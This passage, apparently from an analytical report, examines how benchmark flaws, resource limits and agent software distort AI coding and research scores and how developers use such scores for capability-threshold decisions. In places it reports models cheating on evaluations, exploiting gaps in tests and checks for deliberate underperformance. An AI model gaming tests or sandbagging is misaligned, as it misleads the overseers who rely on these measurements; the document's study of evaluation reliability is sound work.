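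Results on a single task vary even more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times. Scores varied more between identical runs than average scores did between combinations. A comparison based on three runs of each put the weaker combination ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels much of this variation, so a large benchmark is far more stable than a small one.

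### When memory limits change the score

In early 2026, Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the discrepancy to how the harness enforced its limits.

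Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The software that manages containers has one setting for the resources it guarantees each container and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a service that let containers temporarily exceed that amount.

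Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap, using the same Claude model, agent software and tasks each time.

| Resource setting | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear difference from the baseline |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

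Up to about 3x, extra resources prevented crashes but didn't clearly improve the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Going from 3x to no cap lowered the error rate by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost four. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, more than two points of that gain must have come from agents solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

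The task bn-fit-modify, for example, requires some statistical modelling, and some models begin by installing several large Python packages. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory, so a tight limit favours models that happen to take this approach.

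Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, as one would expect, since its tasks use fewer resources. When Anthropic tested 227 tasks with ten attempts at each, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Other faults in the environment can have effects of a similar size. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.AI fixed the environments of all 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks so that they worked properly with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. One fix installed a system package whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.AI found that the environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

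### Time limits and agent software

Time limits affected more attempts than memory did. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of failed attempts had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. The harness still grades whatever an agent has produced when time runs out, and 11.8% of these unfinished attempts passed.

Slow agent software can make a model look less capable. Buchanan and colleagues report in an earlier summary that OpenAI models scored up to 29.9 points lower with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic agent software, than with Codex. In the full paper, the gap is about 20 points for GPT 5.4 and 30 points for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini.

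The researchers then allowed agents up to 32 times the usual time, which closed most of the gap for GPT 5.4 and reduced it to five points for GPT 5.4 mini. Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore due to speed. An evaluator who tested GPT 5.4 mini only with Terminus-2, at the standard time limit, would have badly underestimated its ability.

Gaps this large aren't typical. Liu and Han ran seven models with three agent programs (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching programs changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same program. None of the three programs was consistently best.

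But some models were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two programs on the easier tasks, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one agent program scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference due mostly to the evaluator's setup rather than the model.

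Two other studies found a similar mix. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models with three agent programs on 50 terminal tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by zero to eight points between programs, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested longer chains of requests on the same codebase. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29 points lower with Codex than with mini-SWE-agent, while three stronger models scored within five points of their mini-SWE-agent results with two of the three alternative programs.

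Agent software seems to matter most when it is slow enough to hit a limit, poorly connected to the benchmark or badly suited to a particular model. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether one of these problems will arise, so judging a model's ability using only one agent program is risky.

### What averaging can remove

Of these errors, only the model's own variation averages out. The others mostly lower the score. A chance test failure can make a correct patch fail, while a wrong patch benefits from flakiness only if the test that should catch it sometimes passes by luck.

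| Source of error | Removed by averaging? | Usual effect on the average | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own variation | Yes | None | Run the benchmark more times |
| Flaky tests | No | Too low | Rerun the tests on failed patches |
| Changed dependencies | No | Usually too low | Rerun the reference solution and repair the task |
| Tight limits on time or memory | No | Below what the model could do with more | Raise the limits until scores stop rising |
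| Slow or unsuitable agent software | No | Below what the model could do with better software | Test several programs |

If the tests run out of memory while checking a correct patch, the result is a false rejection. It counts toward β, so the correction formula can account for it. If the agent instead runs out of memory before it writes the patch, a reviewer will rightly judge the unfinished work wrong. The memory limit has then lowered p, the true success rate under those conditions, and better grading can't show what the model would have done with more resources.

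Discarding attempts disrupted by infrastructure problems can also bias a score. Before analyzing why agents failed, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of attempts because of problems such as interrupted services and crashed environments. Counting those attempts as failures would have been unfair, since it would have lowered a 60% pass rate on the remaining attempts to 44%. But excluding them is fair only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. Most of the attempts that crashed in Anthropic's experiment would have failed anyway, so excluding attempts like those would make a score too high.

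### Setting limits to find out what a model can do

Following Anthropic's method, Terminal-Bench 4.0 first ran its tasks with far more resources than agents were expected to need, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. Agents now have eight hours for each task. Terminal-Bench reports that leading models rarely or never run out of time, and that most remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the output limit. It also fixed 19 tasks in which users or test runs had revealed flaky or misspecified behaviour.

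Even with eight hours, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time, and it also exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The makers hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer responses, and they think it might have helped. So some of Sonnet 5's failures may still be due to the setup.

The earlier version 2.1 was less generous. Where a task's limits were too tight, it raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed. This ensures that a known solution can finish, but the limits could still be too tight for an agent, which also has to explore the problem, try approaches that fail and check its work.

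Some resource limits make sense when comparing products, because users care about speed and cost. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic recommends letting containers use up to about three times their guaranteed resources, which prevents most crashes without clearly raising the score. But that cap would be too restrictive for measuring the most a model can do. Removing it raised the success rate by almost four more points, and someone using a model to cause harm wouldn't have to follow the benchmark's memory limits.

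Generous limits also make failures more informative. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times the usual time, few attempts timed out, except among the small Qwen 3.5 models, and several models' scores levelled off with tasks still unsolved. If a task is sound and more time no longer helps, failure is much better evidence that the model can't do it, at least with that agent software.

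## What developers' capability thresholds rest on

Developers use failures of this kind as evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. But the thresholds for AI research describe jobs and rates of progress, not coding tasks, so someone has to judge from the model's passes and failures whether it has reached a threshold.

### The thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Autonomous coding is most relevant to self-improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the safety tests for GPT-5.2, equates High in self-improvement with the ability of a high-performing mid-career research engineer. The table compares this definition with the wording of the three companies' 2025 frameworks.

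| Developer | Thresholds about the work a model can do | Thresholds about the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: matches a performant mid-career research engineer. Critical: outperforms human research scientists | Critical can also mean a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company | Dramatically accelerates AI progress |
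| Google DeepMind | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates |

Anthropic may be close to a threshold based on the pace of progress. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the company expects AI to double its rate of progress soon.

All of these are very different from fixing an issue on GitHub. Before an agent starts a SWE-bench task, a user has noticed and described the problem, and the maintainers have agreed that it deserves a fix. A research engineer has to notice that a training run is going wrong, work out whether the code, the data or the hardware is the cause, and decide whether a repair is worth the delay. A model could be excellent at fixing GitHub issues and mediocre at research engineering.

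The thresholds about research pace are even less directly related to a coding score, because pace depends on the company as well as the model. The same model could speed up one company's research much more than another's, depending on each company's computing power and how much its researchers delegate to the model.

### From SWE-bench to OpenAI's own code

OpenAI's first framework called this area "model autonomy" and included a lower level, Medium. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy, because of its improved coding and research engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the evaluations in its system card, the model scored 61% with OpenAI's internal agent software but only 39% with Agentless, an open-source alternative. OpenAI did not rate o3-mini High, because the model still did poorly on real machine-learning research.

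In December 2025, OpenAI used four self-improvement evaluations for GPT-5.2, which differ in how they grade answers. SWE-bench Verified was not one of them.

OpenAI PRs is the closest to SWE-bench. The agent receives an OpenAI repository as it stood before an employee's pull request, along with a description of the change. Hidden unit tests grade the result. People wrote both the descriptions and the tests, but the tests could still require something the description leaves out, or miss a mistake. Outsiders can't check because the code is private. The setup can also cause failures. In January 2025, o3-mini scored 0% on this evaluation, and OpenAI suspected that the model had trouble calling its tools correctly.

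MLE-Bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. In one, the agent has to identify chemicals from rotated images of molecules. The agent trains a model, and a program compares the model's predictions with answers the agent hasn't seen. OpenAI counts a bronze medal or better as a success. Any method that predicts well enough can pass, so good work is unlikely to be rejected for lacking a name or message that the task never specified. Contamination is a bigger concern, since the contests are public and contestants often publish their solutions.

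In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce recent AI research papers from scratch. It has 20 papers, of which OpenAI used ten, and its rubrics divide the work for all 20 into 8,316 items that can be graded separately. Agents can earn partial credit, so one misjudged item changes the score very little. But a rubric can omit a valid way of getting the same result, and a lenient judge can accept code that doesn't do what an item requires.

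The fourth evaluation, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the code and the experiment's records and has to explain what went wrong. OpenAI already knows the cause, which serves as the oracle. An earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, got the best score, 8%.

OpenAI concluded from these results that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said the company had stopped using OPQA because a review found that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. OpenAI had found the same flaw in SWE-bench Verified.

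The flaw probably didn't change the result for GPT-5.2. Even if half of the OPQA problems had been impossible, a score of 8% overall would have meant only 16% on the others. The decision was also based on three other evaluations. For a model closer to the threshold, the same flaw could have mattered much more.

OpenAI also warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow for small sets of problems. It calculates them by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, which captures differences between runs but not all of the uncertainty from the choice of problems. An impossible problem adds no variation under this method, because the model fails every attempt.

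### The evaluations used for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced a new set of evaluations with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and used the same set for GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement.

| Evaluation | What the agent does | What determines the score | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Finds and fixes bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Known solutions | Rejecting a different but correct diagnosis, or accepting a vague one |
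| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware | Tests of correctness and speed | Accepting code that exploits gaps in the tests |
| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | Training time needed to reach a target | Rewarding a trick that works only at small scale |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves an existing model through further training | The improved model's benchmark scores, with a language model checking for cheating | Missed cheating, or flaws in the benchmarks |
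| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves 72 data-science problems | Predictions compared with hidden answers | Contamination, or tuning to the hidden answers |

The debugging evaluation most closely resembles the work described in the definition of High. It has 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. It also includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 successes out of 41.

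OpenAI reports that this result was below its indicative threshold for High. If every bug counts equally and each model gets one attempt, the threshold must be at least 33 of the 41 bugs. Each bug would then be worth 2.4 percentage points, so a single grading error could change whether a model at the threshold is counted as reaching it.

NanoGPT measures something simpler. If the original training program takes time t₀ to reach the target and the agent's version takes t₁, the score is

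(t₀ − t₁)/t₀

with negative values counted as zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the original. A clock is a very reliable oracle, so there is little doubt that a faster program really is faster. The doubt is about what this implies, and OpenAI acknowledges that success on a small model doesn't show that an agent could run training at the largest scale.

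PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent five hours and one high-end chip to improve a small open-source model. The score shows how much of the gap the agent closes between the original base model and a version that the model's makers trained further to follow instructions:

(S_trial − S_base)/(S_instruct − S_base)

If the base model scores 20% on a benchmark, the makers' version scores 60% and the agent's version scores 50%, the agent gets 0.75. An agent whose version matches or beats the makers' version gets 1, so the evaluation can't measure how far an agent exceeds the makers' result.

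One of the four target benchmarks in PostTrainBench Lite is HumanEval, whose tests Stroebl and colleagues found too weak. Wrong programs that pass those tests could therefore affect a quarter of the combinations in the evaluation. The effect is probably small, because the same tests also grade the two versions used for comparison.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra reached High

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released publicly. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had seen no plausible chance that GPT-5.2 would reach the High threshold.

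OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess High capability separately from "additional informational assessments". The distinction matters for flawed tests because an error in an evaluation that only provides background should matter much less than an error in one with a cut-off.

The September debugging result suggests that a small change may have been enough to reach High. If OpenAI kept that evaluation and its threshold, a model had to solve between one and nine more bugs than GPT-6 Astra, depending on where the threshold lay. Reaching High could therefore have taken anything from a lucky run to a large improvement.

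OpenAI also tracks its own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of a flaw in any one of them, but it doesn't remove errors that many of them share. If several coding benchmarks reject correct work, for example, the index will tend to understate progress by the strongest models.

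### METR's time horizons

METR tries to express results from many tasks in units that people can understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is based on how long a person with relevant expertise typically needs for a task, not how long the model takes. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes.

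To estimate a horizon, METR times people on the tasks, runs the model on them and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is five hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on half of the five-hour tasks and 80% of the 75-minute tasks.

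Grading errors have a much larger effect on the 80% horizon than on the 50% horizon. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct solutions at every task length. The measured success rate is then 0.9 × P(t), which falls to 80% at about 38 minutes and to 50% at four hours. The error lowers the 50% horizon by a fifth but cuts the 80% horizon in half. The effect would be the same if a tenth of the tasks were impossible.

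METR checks for such problems in several ways. In early 2026, it revised its tasks, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. For GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review caught many cases of cheating that an automatic grader might otherwise have counted as successes. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer a list of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading.

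A reviewer can catch a model that cheats, but the choice of tasks is a separate problem. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine must be able to grade them, so they leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work. METR's study of SWE-bench patches supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was much shorter when maintainers graded its patches than when tests did.

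METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models are improving quickly and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

### Results from real research work

Companies can also look at how agents perform on the work researchers give them, which is much closer to the thresholds than any public benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

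Success rates of 25% in one area and 79% in another are hard to compare with a definition based on a research engineer, who would be expected to manage both. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

Naam uses these data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate AI progress. For September 2026, he cites an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models, extrapolated from their scores on the Epoch index. This is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. Google's works out to about nine minutes. When Naam compares estimates for matching models, the gap for OpenAI falls to a factor of 33.

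Naam is probably right that real work is harder for agents than benchmarks suggest, but the 80% horizon exaggerates the difference. Real requests can be impossible too, because the necessary data are missing or the idea doesn't work. With the curve above and k = 1, if only about 19% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 33, while the 50% horizon would fall by only about 40%.

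The OpenAI figures are consistent with a limit of this kind. Agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, but they reach 80% only on 12-minute tasks. The curve with k = 1 predicts a much smaller gap between those lengths. Agents apparently fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Some of these failures may reflect real weaknesses in the agents, so impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

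METR, an outside organisation, assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October 2026 and, according to Naam, found that Anthropic's models were speeding up AI progress. He complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, which makes it hard for others to judge how close the company is to its threshold.

### Why cybersecurity evidence is stronger

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is easier to test. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of those flaws). A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. A working exploit gives the attacker access that the system was supposed to prevent, and that access is evidence that the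 exploit works.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security and paused internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. By September 1, it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

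Some of that evidence came from automated benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full credit if any of them succeeds completely. Extra attempts are less likely to let a wrong solution through than on coding benchmarks, because a failed exploit rarely looks like a successful one.

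Astra scored 100%, but contamination makes the score less informative. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

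Other benchmarks show that cybersecurity graders can still make mistakes:

- SEC-Bench Pro asks models to find flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, two large programs that run JavaScript code. OpenAI found that the public grader could not accurately trace an attack to the flaw responsible, which limited the scores models could reach. It added an agent to investigate the cause.
- ExploitGym requires a model to retrieve a secret from the target, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw. A model that breaks in another way gets no credit. This makes sense as a test of a particular skill, but an unexpected break-in may be just as worrying for safety.

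OpenAI then had its security experts supervise tests on real software. They could stop Astra for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, additional copies that work on parts of a problem. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

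The browser test shows that expert review can add to an automated result. The first exploit worked, so a simple check would have passed it, but only the second proved that Astra could defeat the product people use.

Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets and the resources available to the model may explain the difference. OpenAI also had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system showed that the model could attack "many" systems.

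In exploit development, a failure is much weaker evidence than a success. A working exploit proves that the model can produce one, whereas a failed attempt might mean only that the model needed more time or better tools. For self-improvement, no single piece of code can prove that a model matches a research engineer. OpenAI has to infer that from performance across many tasks, so errors matter whether they overstate or understate performance.

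### How much depended on coding tests

Coding benchmarks graded by hidden tests have become less influential since OpenAI began using SWE-bench Verified, although the company still grades code with tests.

| Decision | Role of test-graded coding |
|---|---|
| o3-mini rated Medium for autonomy, January 2025 | Substantial, since improved coding was one of the main reasons |
| GPT-5.2 ruled out for High self-improvement, December 2025 | Moderate, with hidden unit tests in one of four evaluations |
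| GPT-6 Astra rated Critical for cybersecurity, September 2026 | Small, because working exploits and expert assessments supplied the main evidence |
| GPT-6.2 Astra rated High for self-improvement, November 2026 | Probably small, if OpenAI kept most of its September evaluations |

Of those September evaluations, only KernelGen directly tests whether the agent's code is correct, and it also measures speed. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro probably had little influence on the November decision, since OpenAI had withdrawn its support for both by July.

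The flaws in those public benchmarks therefore give little reason to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra belongs at High. But private evaluations also have the oracle problem, as the unsolvable problems in OPQA show, and outsiders are less able to find errors in them. Independent researchers found many of the bad tests in SWE-bench by reading its tasks and running patches themselves, which they can't do with bugs from OpenAI's internal experiments.

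## When a flawed benchmark can support a threshold decision

A benchmark with bad tests can still settle a threshold decision if the score is far enough from the cut-off. The distance needed depends on what the developer wants to conclude. To show that the model is below the threshold and can do without the extra safeguards, the developer has to allow for false rejections, because some of the model's failures may have been correct work. If the developer wants to show that the model has reached the threshold, the concern is false acceptances, where the tests passed incorrect work.

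### Ruling out and ruling in

Suppose a developer sets the cut-off at a true success rate of 70%. One model scores 62% on a benchmark where α is 0.05 and β is 0.20. The correction formula gives

(0.62 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 76%

so the model has crossed, although its score is eight points short. Another model scores 72% on a benchmark where α is 0.25 and β is 0.05. Its true rate is (0.72 − 0.25)/0.70, or 67%, so it has not crossed. A developer who compared the raw scores with the cut-off would get both decisions wrong.

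In practice, evaluators know the error rates only roughly. If α could be anything from 0.05 to 0.25 and β anything from 0.05 to 0.20, a score of 70% is compatible with a true rate as low as 64% or as high as 87%. A model whose true rate is exactly at the cut-off could score anywhere from 57.5% to 74%. The developer can rule the capability out if the score is below that range and rule it in if the score is above, but can't decide if the score is within it. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, chance variation would widen this undecided range by about four points at each end.

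A developer can also calculate how inaccurate the tests would have to be to reverse a decision. Let q be the score, c the cut-off, α the share of wrong patches the tests accept, and β the share of correct patches they reject. When the developer rules a capability out, the worst case is α = 0, because every error then lowers the score. The true rate reaches the cut-off if β = 1 − q/c. When the developer rules a capability in, the worst case is β = 0, and the true rate falls to the cut-off if α = (q − c)/(1 − c).

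| Score | Decision with a 70% cut-off | Error rate that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Rule out | β of 43% |
| 60% | Rule out | β of 14% |
| 65% | Rule out | β of 7% |
| 75% | Rule in | α of 17% |
| 85% | Rule in | α of 50% |

This makes the evaluator's job easier, since each decision needs an upper limit on only one error rate. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-ABS study. An α of about 15% would be enough to overturn a decision that it had passed a 70% cut-off. Estimates of α on that benchmark run from 13.5%, for three older agents, to 39% for this model, so the score isn't enough to establish that the model passed. With a cut-off of 50%, α would have to be 49% to overturn the decision, and the same score would be fairly good evidence of a pass.

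How much each error rate affects the score also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 70%, each extra point of β lowers the score of a model at the cut-off by 0.7 points, while each extra point of α raises it by 0.3. At 10%, which might be a sensible cut-off for very hard tasks, a point of α changes the score nine times as much as a point of β.

To rule a capability in, a developer also needs evidence that the model didn't remember or find the published fixes. Ruling one out requires evidence that the setup didn't limit the model's performance. Refusals are a particular problem here, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

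Published error rates also need careful reading. Datacurve's figures of 8.5% and 24% for SWE-Bench Pro are almost certainly shares of all trials, not α and β. Treating them as α and β implied an impossible success rate for the best model. It would also mean that at most 24% of verdicts could be wrong, but VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts on about a third of the trials. That is consistent with the sum of the two figures, 32.5%.

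On that reading, the tests made the sampled agents look 15.5 points worse than they were, and both error rates are higher than they first appear. If half the patches passed, then 65.5% were correct, β was 37% and α was 25%. But these rates can't apply to the best model on the full benchmark, because its score limits β to about 20%.

### What each mistake costs

Wrongly ruling out a dangerous capability is usually worse than wrongly ruling one in, because people may misuse the model before anyone notices the error. Ruling out a capability should therefore require stronger evidence.

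Manufacturers face a similar choice when they approve a production process, and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard rule. Applied to a capability threshold, it works as follows. Let π be the probability that the model has crossed. Treating the model as safe has an expected cost of π × c_miss, where c_miss is the cost of missing a dangerous model. Treating it as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − π) × c_alarm, where c_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. The developer should therefore treat the model as below the threshold only if

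π ≤ c_alarm/(c_miss + c_alarm)

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) expresses this imbalance as the ratio of the two costs. The table shows how much the ratio matters for the 70% cut-off, assuming all combinations of error rates in the ranges above are equally likely and ignoring chance variation in the score.

| Cost of a missed threshold compared with a false alarm | Largest acceptable chance that the model has crossed | Score at which to add safeguards |
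|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 66% |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 61% |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 59% |

In this example, a developer who waited for a score of 70% would act too late even if a false alarm were as bad as a missed threshold. How much worse one mistake is than the other is a matter of judgment, and the developer may not be the best judge, because a false alarm hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a missed threshold falls on other people.

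OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 give some idea of how disruptive a precaution can be. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but a 17.2% increase for other models offset about 85% of that decline. These figures don't include the value of the delayed work on Astra, but they suggest that a temporary restriction can be less disruptive than it seems. It is also much easier to lift a restriction than to withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

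### Why a stable ranking is not enough

A threshold decision depends on how high an agent scores, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. If repairs to a benchmark raised every agent's score by 12 points, the rank correlation between scores before and after the repairs would be exactly 1, yet several agents might cross the threshold. People who defend flawed benchmarks often point out that repairs barely change which model comes first. This is true of Terminal-Bench, where the rank correlation was 0.958, but that figure doesn't show whether the original scores were accurate enough for a threshold decision.

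The repairs to Terminal-Bench also changed some scores much more than others. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line to the results for 19 agents, which puts the new score at 1.04 times the old one plus 2.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code scored over seven points above the line and rose three places. The two weakest agents, both below 40% originally, scored lower after the repairs. An agent that originally scored 60% and ended up seven points above the line would now score about 72%, enough to cross a 70% cut-off.

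Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks, each going from a pass rate of at most 15% to more than 50%. On one of them, which requires a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. A developer who set a threshold on the old version would have been relying partly on faults in tasks like these.

Scores vary even more between benchmarks. Leading models had similar scores on public leaderboards in May 2026, but VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE and its nearest competitor scored 54%. The tasks are different, so the results can differ without either benchmark being wrong. A cut-off of 70% means little unless the developer also specifies the benchmark and its version.

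Rankings can support one kind of threshold decision. If experts have good independent evidence that a model is below a threshold, a clearly weaker model is probably below it too. The gap in the rankings has to be large, since repairs to Terminal-Bench moved agents by up to three places. This argument is most useful for smaller, cheaper models, because a company's new flagship is usually stronger than its last one.

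### Continual repair

Terminal-Bench's makers now treat it like software that needs regular maintenance. Its version numbers have three parts, and users can tell from the part that changes what to do with earlier results.

| Part of the version number | Kinds of change | What to do with earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0 to 4.0 | Different tasks, instructions, tools or resource limits | Run the agents again |
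| Second | Loosening an overly strict test or closing a loophole | Regrade the saved work |
| Third | Documentation, or fixing the version of an outside package | Keep them |

Regrading is especially useful for safety decisions. If a test turns out to have rejected correct work, a developer can regrade a released model's saved solutions to find out whether the model had crossed a threshold. Rerunning the model takes more computing power and may be impossible if it is no longer available.

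The rules also affect how maintainers should fix a task whose description doesn't match its tests. Buchanan and colleagues explain that Z.AI corrected Terminal-Bench by adding the missing requirement to the instructions, while Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Changing the test doesn't give the agent part of the answer, and under the new rules it requires only a regrade. But a looser test may let wrong solutions through, as the loosened Pylint test did.

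The main drawback of continual repair is that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, including two that every current model in each leading family had solved five times out of five. Such tasks are useless for comparing those models, but removing them lowers scores. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks and the makers remove ten that it always solves. Its score falls to 60 of 90, or 67%, which is below a 70% cut-off even though the model hasn't changed. Developers would need to rerun a few familiar models on each new version and reset the cut-off.

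Two other tasks were removed because models refused to do them. Removing them makes sense for a product comparison but could be a mistake for a safety threshold, since models are more likely to refuse tasks that resemble something dangerous.

Maintenance also takes judgment that benchmark makers can't fully automate. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs only hid the symptom, for example by loosening a pattern that a test looked for. Their auditing system flagged tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 57% of those needed repair. The system did better on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Reviewers confirmed 12 of its 14 flags there, but it missed an incorrect reference answer and a grader that gave inconsistent results.

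### Private tasks and expert graders

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it called for more benchmarks with privately written tasks and trained human graders. Its example was GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that professionals based on their own work, each reviewed five times on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work from the model and a professional.

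This approach avoids several of the problems with hidden tests. Models can't have seen private tasks in training, and an expert can recognise a good solution that the task's author didn't think of. It also compares the model with a professional, which matches a threshold such as "a mid-career research engineer" much more closely than a pass rate does.

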